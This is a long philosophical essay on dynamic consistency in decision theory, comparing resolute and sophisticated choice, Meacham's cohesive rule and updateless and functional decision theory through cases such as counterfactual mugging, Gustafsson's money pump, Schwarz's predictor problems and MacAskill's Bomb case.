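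| Rule | What she does | Charity gets | She keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, initial utilities | Invests, then gives it all | $150 | $0 |
| Cohesive, current utilities | Invests, then keeps it all | $0 | $150 |
| Sophisticated choice | Gives today | $100 | $0 |

Under the current-utilities version, she ends up like Hammond's potential addict. She invests to give more later, but then follows her new values and keeps the money. Unlike the alcoholic, she has obeyed the rule throughout, yet charity gets less than if she had given today. The initial-utilities version avoids this by requiring her to act on values she no longer has, perhaps for the rest of her life.

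A resolute chooser who planned to invest and give would also give the $150. But McClennen wants resolve to make sense to the later self too, and Piper illustrates how it can. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up at dinner, so she considers having a dentist wire her jaw shut. Piper scores the outcomes as follows:

| | Stick to the diet | Have her jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
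| Irene when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene at dinner | 3 | 1 | 5 |

At dinner, Irene would most like to abandon the diet. But if she were the sort of person who did that, she would already have had her jaw wired, which she likes even less than dieting. So by both her earlier preferences and her preferences at dinner, she does better if she can trust herself to diet than if she has to have her jaw wired.

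The donor's first plan fails this test. After her values change, she gains nothing from giving $150, just as she would have gained nothing from having given $100 earlier. A plan to invest, give $120 and keep $30 does better, because her earlier self prefers it to giving $100 immediately and her later self prefers it to having nothing. McClennen's argument therefore supports a compromise between the two sets of values, whereas Meacham's formulas each use only one set.

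The compromise still depends on her later self comparing $30 with what she would have had if her earlier self had not trusted her. Once she has the $150, she could keep it. Piper would add that breaking the plan damages the coherence of her self, but also allows preferences to change as a person's character develops. Someone whose values have changed this much might reasonably think keeping the old plan is the incoherent choice.

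### When the prior leaves something out

An agent's probabilities can also be inadequate, because she may not have thought of every possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of a new possibility. They are concerned that AI systems might rush to commit themselves before their rivals do, and so fail to consider everything that matters first.

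They use a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight on. A predictor moves first, having perfectly predicted how Alice will respond to either move. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare whatever it does, but dares if it expects her to swerve in response. Her best policy is therefore always to dare.

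There may also be crazy predictors, who dare regardless of Alice's policy. If she thinks a predictor has probability *p* of being crazy, always daring is worth −10*p*, while swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1. Swerving is better if *p* is above 1/10.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring, sees the predictor dare, and only then realises that it might be crazy. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to be updateless. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to her policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had if she had known of the possibility. She then follows the policy that is best by that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with what she has already done.

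Choosing a new prior differs from conditionalising because Alice sets aside her evidence about the predictor's type. A normal predictor would have swerved under her original policy, so she can infer that this one, which dared, is crazy. If her new prior gives each type a probability of 1/2, always daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If it gives the crazy type only 1/20, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes.

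A resolute chooser doesn't have to crash, because on Piper's account new information can release her from her plan. If she then makes a new plan from her current standpoint, the predictor has already dared, so she compares −1 for swerving with −10 for daring and swerves, however unlikely crazy predictors seemed at the start. The cohesive rule's advice depends on what counts as her initial credences. Her actual first credences leave out crazy predictors, but an ur-prior might include them.

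Open-mindedness can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose Alice would give the crazy type a probability of 1/2 once she thought of it. A normal predictor can foresee this and dare in order to make her think of it. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would get 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent whose awareness grows cannot both follow the best policy by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation.

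*Open-minded updatelessness* also defines an agent who is open-minded except when that would make her exploitable. In this game she keeps daring, a policy worth −5 by her own revised prior, so the authors prefer the first version. A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The authors answered that an open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. They are right by the revised prior, since −1 is better than −5, but the commenter is right by the prior Alice had when she made the commitment.

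LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) describes the aim as combining the advantages of updating and not updating. But the result depends on how the agent sets her new prior, and there is no agreed method for doing so. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about. This doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility, which Alice needs to know. Critics add that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones, so the ratios shouldn't always stay fixed.

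Macé and colleagues do not settle whether agents should be open-minded about their values too. If the donor revised her values in this way, she could end up keeping the $150, as she does under Meacham's current-utilities version.

### Choosing a plan as a different problem

All these views assume that it makes sense to ask which plan an agent would choose if one choice at the start settled everything. McClennen's condition of normal-form/extensive-form coincidence (NEC) requires her to accept the same plans when she carries them out step by step. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), argues that being able to choose a whole plan can put an agent in a different situation, with worse options.

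His example, adapted from one by Arif Ahmed, begins with Newcomb's problem for smaller stakes. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. She can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor infallibly foresees which of these she chooses but can't foresee how the coin lands. Before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must also bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes she took. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The six plans have these payoffs, with averages for the coin:

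| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Schwarz uses a version of causal decision theory in which an agent may choose an option only if it still looks best once she supposes that she will choose it. If several options pass this test, she takes the one with the highest value on that supposition.

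Suppose she has to choose a whole plan. If she considers taking one box and betting "right", she becomes sure that the predictor expected one box. But then taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks better, at $175. If she considers that plan instead, she becomes sure that the predictor expected both boxes, in which case the plan would lose her $25. Only tossing the coin passes the test, because each prediction is then equally likely, so the plan is worth $75 and no other plan looks better.

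Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. She can intend to take one box because she expects to bet "right" afterwards, and given that bet, switching to both boxes would cost her $100. Once she has taken one box, she knows that the infallible predictor predicted this, so she bets "right" and ends up with $125. That is $50 more than she could expect from choosing a plan.

Choosing a whole plan gives her more control, but the opaque box then has only a 50% chance of being full, whereas it is certain to be full if she makes the choices separately. If the box is full, she can expect $125 from either the coin plan or taking one box and betting "right". If it is empty, the coin plan is worth $25, while taking one box and betting "right" loses $75.

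This undermines the claim that resolve is always beneficial. A resolute chooser who uses Schwarz's theory and obeys NEC has to follow the coin plan, so she expects $50 less than someone who takes each choice as it comes. NEC requires her to copy a choice she would make in a worse situation, even though she has no changing tastes or weakness of will to overcome.

An evidential decision theorist avoids the mismatch. For her, taking one box and betting "right" is worth $125, more than any other plan, and she has no reason to depart from it at either stage. The causal version of the cohesive rule can do much worse. Suppose the predictor had already acted when the agent held her initial credences, which gave a 60% chance that it had predicted one box. The best strategy by those credences is to take both boxes and bet "wrong", worth 0.6 × 175 − 0.4 × 25 = $95. But the predictor is infallible, so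 everyone who follows that strategy loses $25.

Even DC can fail on Schwarz's theory. In another of his examples, an agent can press one button and then a second:

| Plan | Predictor expected only the first | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, only pressing both buttons passes the test. Planning to press only the first fails because, given that plan, pressing neither would pay $15. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there passes the test. Stopping pays $12 and pressing both pays $10, so she abandons her plan.

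Schwarz also considers a more permissive theory that lets the agent choose any option that passes the test, even if another passing option is better. It satisfies DC in problems like these, where no new information arrives between choices. It also lets her carry out any plan she could choose at the start, except in some unusual cases where she is unsure of her own later choices.

A commenter, Dmitri, replied with a case in which planning seems to help. An agent picks one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with. It left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100 in the previous one. No sensible plan includes a swap, because she could pick the second box at the start for free. But once she has a box, she should swap according to causal decision theory. If *x* is her credence that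 she will keep it, keeping it is worth 100*x* − 100 and swapping is worth 100*x* − 60. So she pays $60 for an empty box when she could have kept one for nothing.

Schwarz replied that none of the plans to keep a box passes his test, so she can't rationally settle on one, although she could randomise if she had a way to. He still found the case worrying. A resolute chooser who somehow settled on keeping her box would save $60, whereas the chooser in his first example gives up an expected $50 by matching her choices to her plan. NEC is easier to defend if it covers only problems where having to choose a whole plan doesn't change the options the agent is likely to face.

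## Whether to follow a plan after learning more

Even where having to choose a whole plan leaves an agent's prospects unchanged, she ranked her plans before learning something she now knows. She has since drawn a white ball, or heard "tails", and by her present beliefs and desires, another act is better than the one her plan prescribes. Critics ask why the old ranking should still count. Resolute choice, the cohesive rule and updateless decision theory (UDT) all face this question, but some of the critics' arguments are stronger against one view than against another.

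### Being consistent without following the best plan

An agent can refuse to do what she ranked highest at the start and still satisfy McClennen's dynamic consistency (DC). For example, a sophisticated chooser who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging satisfies DC because she never planned to pay.

Her plan is still worse than paying when judged by the prior, and a stricter definition could count that as a failure. In a discussion with Kollin, who posts as SMK, another participant called a decision theory dynamically stable if its followers act the same whether or not they can commit themselves. Sophisticated choice fails that test. Kollin thought the definition sounded "a bit question-begging", and he seems right. The definition treats it as a fault when an agent doesn't do what she would have committed herself to, but whether that is a fault is the point in dispute. Defenders of the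 earlier plan need some other reason why she should follow it.

### How a resolute chooser resists temptation

Kollin's impression is that most philosophers think resolute choice is irrational or doesn't make sense, at least as a decision rule based on preference. Gustafsson argues in detail for a similar conclusion, because his money-pump arguments fail if people can escape the pump by sticking to a plan.

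His opening example is an academic in 1955 whose preferences go in a circle. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She already has the contract for the full professorship. To exploit someone like her who thinks ahead, the dean can make up to three offers:

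- She can pay $20 to end the negotiation and keep the full professorship.
- If she declines, she can swap it for the associate post.
- If she declines again, she can swap it for the assistant post or keep it for free.

At the last offer, she would take the assistant post. Foreseeing this, she would take the associate post at the second offer, because she prefers it to the assistant post. So at the first offer, she is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, and she pays the $20. A resolute chooser instead plans to decline every offer and keeps the full professorship for free.

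Gustafsson asks how she manages to decline the last offer when she prefers the assistant post. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The outcomes in a decision tree should describe everything the agent cares about. If she values steadfastness, that is already part of her overall preferences, and a separate "second-order" preference for it adds nothing.
2. If she still prefers the assistant post overall, then declining it is irrational.
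3. Perhaps adopting the plan changed her preferences, or left her unable to depart from it. But then adopting it was an extra option that the tree left out, and she remains exploitable in the original problem, which lacks that option.
4. Perhaps she has always cared about keeping to her plans, so that she prefers "full professorship, having kept to my plan" to "assistant post, having broken it".
5. But her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and the bare fact that she adopted it gives her no reason to keep to it. Caring about the plan for its own sake is irrational.
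6. So resolve gives her no rational way out, and what she should choose depends only on the parts of the tree she can still reach.

Gustafsson calls the last claim Decision-Tree Separability. It does much the same work as McClennen's separability (SEP).

David Gauthier's reply to the second step is that the academic still does better by following her plan than she would have done without it, since she keeps the full professorship without paying $20. Gustafsson answers, as Michael Bratman had, that this comparison mattered when she adopted the plan, but at the last offer her alternative is the assistant post, which she prefers.

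Gustafsson also cites Buchak for the view that an agent can follow a plan against her preference. Buchak's defence of risk-weighted choosers doesn't depend on this view, however, because she thinks they can also be rational over time by being sophisticated. But a sophisticated risk-weighted chooser can end up with a plan she ranks below the one a resolute chooser carries out.

Gustafsson discusses three of the accounts of resolve that McClennen gave over the years. In McClennen's 1990 book, the agent's preferences change when she adopts a plan. Gustafsson replies that if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, the original ones still look irrational. This reply seems fair for circular preferences, but it doesn't apply to Machina's agent, who uses the same function V before and after the draw.

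Later, McClennen appealed to a second-order preference for steadfastness, and then to an overriding preference not to be money pumped. Gustafsson points out that nobody can money pump the academic once she has declined to pay the $20, so the overriding preference wouldn't stop her from accepting the later swaps. She can foresee this at the first offer, so the free professorship is already unavailable to her. He thinks it would be irrational to treat its loss as a reason not to pay.

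I think the argument's fifth step is the most open to challenge. Gustafsson can say that the academic preferred the assistant post to the full professorship even when she made her plan. Someone with Allais's preferences has a stronger case for following her plan, because at 8:55 she wanted herself to gamble if she drew a white ball. Her plan therefore expressed a preference about the choice she now faces. Gustafsson could answer that she wanted this only because of the overall odds, which no longer apply. Machina would say that a risk she has already run can still matter to her.

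Gustafsson admits that he departs from a purely formal decision theory by ruling out some preferences as irrational. He accepts that Machina's mother may care about a finished coin toss, because it makes the outcome fair. He therefore needs to explain why an agent may care about past fairness but not past risk, and the threat of exploitation doesn't explain this.

Gustafsson raises a related objection about agents with gaps in their preferences. Petersen's agent, for example, keeps the gamble because taking $49 would leave her worse off than if she had taken the $50 she gave up. In an online exchange, Gustafsson wrote that an option the agent could have chosen earlier "should not concern" her later. If she has no preference between the gamble and $49, he sees nothing irrational in taking the $49. The combination of choices is still bad, but he blames the gap in her preferences.

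Decision-Tree Separability also rules out paying Omega after tails, because the agent can no longer reach the heads branch. But the fifth step has less force against UDT. An updateless agent may never have made a plan, so she isn't attached to one for its own sake. She pays because she thinks Omega's prediction depends on what her algorithm returns. The second step also has little force against her, since it assumes that her preference at the moment of choice comes from her updated probabilities.

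### Choices at points the agent never reached

In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) found a less obvious drawback of resolute choice. An option's value to a resolute chooser can depend on what she would have chosen at a decision point she never reached.

In his example, which a coin toss can stand in for, the agent faces one choice after heads and another after tails. After heads, she can take a 50% chance of $112, a 50% chance of $100, or $40 for sure. After tails, she can take a 50% chance of $100 or $40 for sure. Wakker values her plans using estimates by Tversky and Kahneman of how people weigh money and probabilities:

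| Choice after heads | Plan to gamble after tails | Plan to take $40 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| 50% chance of $100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| $40 for sure | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is to gamble both times, taking the $112 gamble after heads. If that gamble had never been available, the best plan would be to take $40 both times, which is the only plan with no risk, so she would take the $40 after heads.

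Most economists had assumed that a resolute chooser evaluates her options after heads by holding fixed her plan for tails, as in the "resolute conditioning" of Grant and colleagues. If A is her planned choice after tails, an option R is worth V(R, A). With A fixed as the gamble, the 50% chance of $100 is worth 24.2 and the sure $40 is worth 23.9, so she would prefer to gamble. But she planned to gamble after tails only because she expected to have the $112 gamble after heads. Wakker therefore thinks she should value R at

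max over C of V(R, C),

where C ranges over everything she could have chosen after tails. He proves that resolute choosers maximise this quantity at every choice point.

Wakker invites readers who dislike this result to question resolute choice instead of his analysis, though he doesn't say that the result refutes resolute choice. He also gives an example that might make them uneasy, in which someone prefers an even chance of X or Y to either alone. The coin lands heads and she takes X. Asked why, she says that it's as good as an even chance of X or Y, because she would have taken Y after tails. Wakker notes that some readers will call this a "vacuous promise", since she will never have to keep it. In his version of Machina's example, the mother announces before the toss that Benjamin will get the gift on tails, which gives her a source of commitment other than her attitude to risk.

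Border and Segal show that if the agent's plan for everything else stays fixed, her preferences at her present choice approach expected utility as the probability of reaching that choice shrinks. In the earlier coin example, for instance, each added toss moved the risk-weighted cutoff closer to the expected utility cutoff. The influence of the past is therefore less worrying, since a resolute chooser who counts every risk she has ever run may still behave almost like an expected utility maximiser. But Wakker shows that this convergence can fail when her best choice elsewhere depends on the option she is considering now.

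This problem mostly disappears for the prior-based rules. Expected utility is a sum over the branches, so the best choice after tails is usually the same whatever the agent does after heads. The exceptions are cases where one branch affects another, as with Dai's two copies, who win only if they choose differently.

### Why initial credences should count

The prior-based rules face a more direct version of the complaint. In Meacham's formulation, the objection is that an agent should choose what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones.

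His reply to a critic who asks why the agent should do what is reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility by her current credences, the critic has assumed that standard decision theory is right. If it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences.

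The critic might instead be asking why anyone should believe the cohesive rule. Meacham says that we should believe it to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct, and that it does better than standard decision theory in several cases. This is a fair answer, but it means that cases in which the rule's advice looks terrible count against it.

The philosopher William MacAskill tried to find such a case, but his example fails. He imagined someone who at first expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. He thought that, judging by the prior, she should still choose avocado. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. As with the used car, she can use what she learns to carry out a policy without using it to rank policies.

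### The Bomb case

MacAskill gives a stronger example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put a bomb in the left box if it predicted she would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing there. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note explaining that it put the bomb there because it predicted she would take the right box.

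Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, requires her to take the left box and burn. As Schwarz describes it, she should ask what would happen if the theory recommended "left". The simulation would then also have chosen "left", so the box would almost certainly be empty and she would save $100.

UDT and the evidential version of the cohesive rule have the same implication if the prediction concerns what she would do on seeing the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box even when it contains a bomb has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, and a policy of taking the right box in that situation costs almost exactly $100. Taking the left box is therefore better unless D is above 10²⁶.

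MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should take the act with the highest payoff. Paying Omega after hearing "tails" also violates it, as does leaving behind the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The principle doesn't apply to Raiffa's urn, because the resolute chooser faces a gamble there.

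A resolute chooser can also avoid the bomb. If she first hears of the boxes when she sees them, she has no plan to follow and can pay the $100. Even if she had made a plan, she might have ranked plans by their worst outcome and so ruled out going left.

The conflict also arises with ordinary numbers. Some readers object to the original ones because an agent told that the predictor errs so rarely should suspect that she has been misinformed. Suppose instead that the predictor errs once in a thousand cases and the bomb would destroy only $10,000 of her property. By the prior, going left costs $10 on average and going right costs $99.90. The prior-based rules still require her to go left to avoid paying $100, even when she can see that going left will lose her $10,000.

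Demski compares her to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one and lost. He can complain about his luck, but losing doesn't make the bet unwise. In the case as described, people who would go left almost never find a bomb. Demski also says that a follower of functional decision theory and a critic disagree about what the problem is. The critic thinks the agent must choose between burning and paying $100, however she got there, while the follower treats that choice as one small part of a larger problem and weights it only by its probability.

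The agent's situation differs importantly from a gambler's because she can still take the right box, whereas a gambler who has lost has no further choice to make. Demski's argument shows that it is good to be the sort of person who would go left, but it shows that she should go left now only if one already accepts that a policy's value under the prior determines which act is rational.

### Caring about oneself and not one's copies

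Dai, writing in the same thread as Demski, thought one version of the Bomb argument works, at least if UDT is meant for humans. He first asked what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have gone left whatever the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In that case, seeing a bomb shows only that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also permits her to take the right box.

If the simulation saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. A selfish agent could then reason as follows. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, going left will kill her. She should therefore go right.

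UDT can't represent this reasoning because its utility function is defined over complete histories of the world, with nothing in them marked as "me". The agent has to care about the real person's $100 even if she is the simulation. Dai thinks humans plausibly do have self-locating values, which depend on who in the world one is. He doesn't see why anyone would build such values into an AI, so he thinks the Bomb case is a problem for UDT as a theory for humans but not for AIs.

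A commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to going left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that going right was now rational given her values. He wasn't sure how to respond to that "unless we can show that such indexically selfish values are wrong somehow". The commenter suggested that she could adopt UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only people who failed to commit and then saw the bomb. Dai replied that she would then no longer be selfish in the original sense, and might be reluctant to make such a change without much more thought.

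Dai later offered a similar explanation for why paying Omega looks bizarre to many people, but it seems to account for only part of the problem. If a predictor can work out what someone will do without creating a conscious copy of her, she can be sure she is the real person. UDT still requires her to burn, so whether or not she is selfish, the critic can object that UDT gives weight to possibilities she has ruled out. One could count caring only about the actual world as another self-locating value, but then almost every critic of UDT has self-locating values.

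### Treating the later self as another agent

Anthony DiGiovanni denies that a person's earlier and later selves share a standpoint. He relies on the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", the view that what is rational for someone at a time doesn't depend on what she believed or intended at other times. On this view, her earlier self matters only as another agent with whom she might need to coordinate.

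Suppose someone thinks about the transparent boxes on Monday and wants to be a person who takes only the first box. On Tuesday, she sees what both boxes contain, and taking both gives her $1,000 more. DiGiovanni says that Monday's policy is best only by a prior under which the boxes' contents are uncertain, and on Tuesday she isn't uncertain. Anyone who insists that she still choose the best policy by that prior is assuming the updateless answer.

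He agrees that if she could bind herself on Monday, she should. But intending to take one box doesn't bind her, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it. He thinks people keep resolutions to go to the gym or guard a friend's secret because habit or conscience makes keeping them attractive when the time comes. He doubts that anything similar would help someone who can see the money in both boxes.

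This argument applies to resolute choice as much as to UDT. A resolute chooser could point out that people routinely act on intentions they formed a moment earlier. DiGiovanni answers that in most such cases, either they learn nothing relevant between deciding and acting, or the earlier decision has already determined what they do.

DiGiovanni also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver who is good at predicting people will rescue a stranded traveller from the desert only if he expects her to pay him once they reach the city. Joe Carlsmith asked why the traveller wouldn't just pay, if she would have gone to great lengths in the desert to make sure she did. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother, who values her child's life as much as the traveller does, wouldn't burn $5 if the driver demanded it after the rescue.

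The comparison assumes that the mother and the traveller are in the same position, but the driver made his prediction about the traveller. If he had rescued the traveller because he predicted that her mother would pay, the mother's case would be just as puzzling as the original. A defender of UDT can say that the traveller's later self isn't merely another agent, since she produces the output that the driver predicted.

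Even so, DiGiovanni's charge of question-begging is no weaker than Meacham's. DiGiovanni judges success by what the agent now knows, while Meacham judges it by the agent's initial credences. The usual reason to prefer the better-informed standpoint is that more information leads to better choices. Good's theorem supports this for problems like the used-car example, but it doesn't cover problems in which how the agent would use the information affects what she finds.

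DiGiovanni accepts that persuading oneself to believe in updatelessness could be reasonable in advance, but he worries that people then apply the belief to cases this justification doesn't cover. For example, an agent considering a fact of mathematics may never have had an earlier self who could have made a bargain about it. People may also mistake their intentions for commitments, and so give up money without gaining anything from being predictable.

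### A theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied tries to keep UDT's recommendations while granting that the acts can be irrational. He asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. In his example, Omega knows something embarrassing about a person and will threaten to reveal it unless she pays $100, but only if it expects her to pay. Everyone agrees that she should commit beforehand to refusing, if she can. The great commitment covers every problem of this kind, including those she hasn't thought of.

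Someone who made that commitment and then faced the bomb would take the left box. She could think this irrational and do it anyway out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, from commitment theory, the study of how people should "force" their future selves to be irrational. He considers Meacham's rule the closest thing in academic work to functional decision theory, but thinks it harder to accept than his own proposal because it implies that burning to death is rational.

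This removes Guaranteed Payoffs as an objection, since that principle concerns rational acts. It also makes the theory easier to accept for people who believe, as DiGiovanni does, that commitments are valuable when they work. Schmied admits that it is an empirical question whether a person could keep such a commitment while looking at a bomb. He thinks she could, and points out that people get up early by deciding to the night before.

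The commitment may also cover less than Schmied claims. One commenter thought that it would make people updateless only about what they learn after making it. If Omega scanned a causal decision theorist last year, she gains nothing by committing today to pay. Schmied answers that hardly anyone has faced a predictor accurate enough for this to matter. That may be true in practice, but the predictor in the Bomb case is long dead, so it matters when the agent made her commitment.

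Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically" good. It is good by definition to have made whatever commitments were worth making, but the definition doesn't determine which commitments those are. To work that out, the agent still has to choose a prior and a standpoint, and decide what her commitment can affect. Schmied prefers the usual framing, in which taking the left box is the correct decision, though he thinks defending it leads into metaphysics.

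### Acts, dispositions and bindings

Much of this dispute comes from mixing up what it is rational to do, what disposition is worth having, and what an agent would bind herself to. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes evaluating acts from evaluating dispositions, rules or characters. It also separates the standard for a right act from the procedure people should use to choose. In chess, for example, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose to one who follows good rules of thumb.

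In a comment on Schmied's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that causal and functional decision theory are both correct, because the first describes the rational act and the second describes the rational decision algorithm. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always output the best act, although we expect it to.

The answers vary even within the cases already discussed. The table assumes that the agent at Raiffa's urn has Allais's preferences and gets nothing for an orange ball. In the other cases, she maximises expected utility, and the predictor has already made its prediction by the time she can bind herself:

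| Case | Best act once she knows | Best disposition, judged before any prediction or draw | What she would bind herself to just before finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raiffa's urn, white ball | Take the $1 million | Gamble | Gamble |
| Transparent boxes | Take both | Take only the first | Causal: take both. Evidential: take only the first |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Refuse | Pay | Causal: refuse. Evidential: pay |
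| Bomb | Take the right box | Take the left box | Causal: right box. Evidential: left box |

The last two columns differ because a disposition can be worth having even when it is too late to gain anything by acquiring it. A causal decision theorist whom Omega has already scanned is in this position.

The critics' arguments are strongest in the first column, where Gustafsson, MacAskill and DiGiovanni all hold that the agent should do what is best given what she now knows. The pragmatic argument for resolute choice, that resolute people do better by their own standards, belongs in the second column. McClennen and Gauthier also need the principle that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit denied this, and used the term "rational irrationality" for cases where someone has good reason to make herself disposed to act irrationally. Machina does not need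 the principle, because his agent already prefers to gamble once she has drawn a white ball, so he rejects the first column's entry for the urn. Meacham's rule and UDT are also theories about acts, and their defenders reject the first column's entries for the mugging and, on the evidential reading, for the transparent boxes and the bomb.

Someone who accepts the first column could still try to capture what is attractive about UDT by evaluating acts, rules and dispositions separately. Schmied attributes a view like this to MacAskill, called "Global CDT", which uses causal decision theory to evaluate each of them. But Schmied doubts that it works for a mugging with a coin whose result was inevitable. Someone who first considers the game after learning the result would judge that even the disposition to pay only loses money, because the other result was never possible. So evaluating dispositions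 instead of acts doesn't make her pay unless she evaluates them from her perspective before she learned how the coin landed.
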